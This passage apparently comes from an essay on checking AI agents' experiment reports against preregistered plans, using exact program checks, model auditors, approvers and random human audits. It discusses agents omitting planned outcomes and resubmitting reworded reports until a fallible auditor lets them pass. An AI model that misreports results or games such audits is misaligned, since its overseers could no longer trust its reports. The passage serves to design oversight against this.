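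Cummins and colleagues note that registrations often contain too little detail for anyone to deviate from them. RegCheck returns "insufficient evidence" in such cases. That is fair to a human researcher who filled in a short form years ago, but an agent can write a precise plan in minutes. When an agent's plan gets this verdict, the team should treat it as a failure and not call the result confirmatory.

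Auditors can share the author's blind spots, just as reviewers of plans can. About two thirds of the 936 agents ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents built on the same model families missed the same things. A program that recounts the failures avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

### What should follow a mismatch

Each journal could decide for itself whether to act on COMPare's letters. A team that uses agents can avoid this problem by writing into the plan what will happen if the report departs from it, before anyone knows whom that rule will favor.

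The right response to a flagged mismatch depends on how reliable the check is. A program that finds 880 scored items instead of 906, or no result for a planned outcome, is almost certainly right, so it can block the report automatically. A language model that wrongly flags 27% of honest reports should instead send the relevant passages to the approver, who decides whether there is a real mismatch.

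Letting an agent resubmit a rejected report is as much of a problem as letting it resubmit a rejected plan. If an auditor catches selective reporting 67% of the time and its errors are independent, at least one of three rewrites would get through in 70% of cases. An exact check gives the same result every time, so rewording the report doesn't help it pass. Once the approver has confirmed a mismatch with the plan, the agent may correct the report, but passing a later audit should not restore the confirmatory label.

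Labeling a result "exploratory" also needs to have practical consequences. If the team agreed to adopt a training method on the condition that it passed its test, that agreement should lapse when the report contains an unexplained change to the outcome, the data or the verdict rule. Otherwise, everyone will act as though the test had succeeded, despite the label. A minor deviation that could not have affected the verdict needs only a note.

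A person should also check some reports in full by rerunning the code and reading the log. If an agent leaves out planned outcomes in ten of 200 reports and a person checks 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the ten is about 66%. If the person finds one, the team should recheck all 200, much as a regulator that catches a laboratory breaking the rules may stop trusting its other studies.

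Strict enforcement is hard in medicine because repeating a trial can take years and editors will be reluctant to discard its main result over a changed outcome. An agent can often repeat a test in an afternoon. If its report fails the comparison, the team can usually write a new plan, draw 906 fresh items per arm and count the extra test against the error budget.
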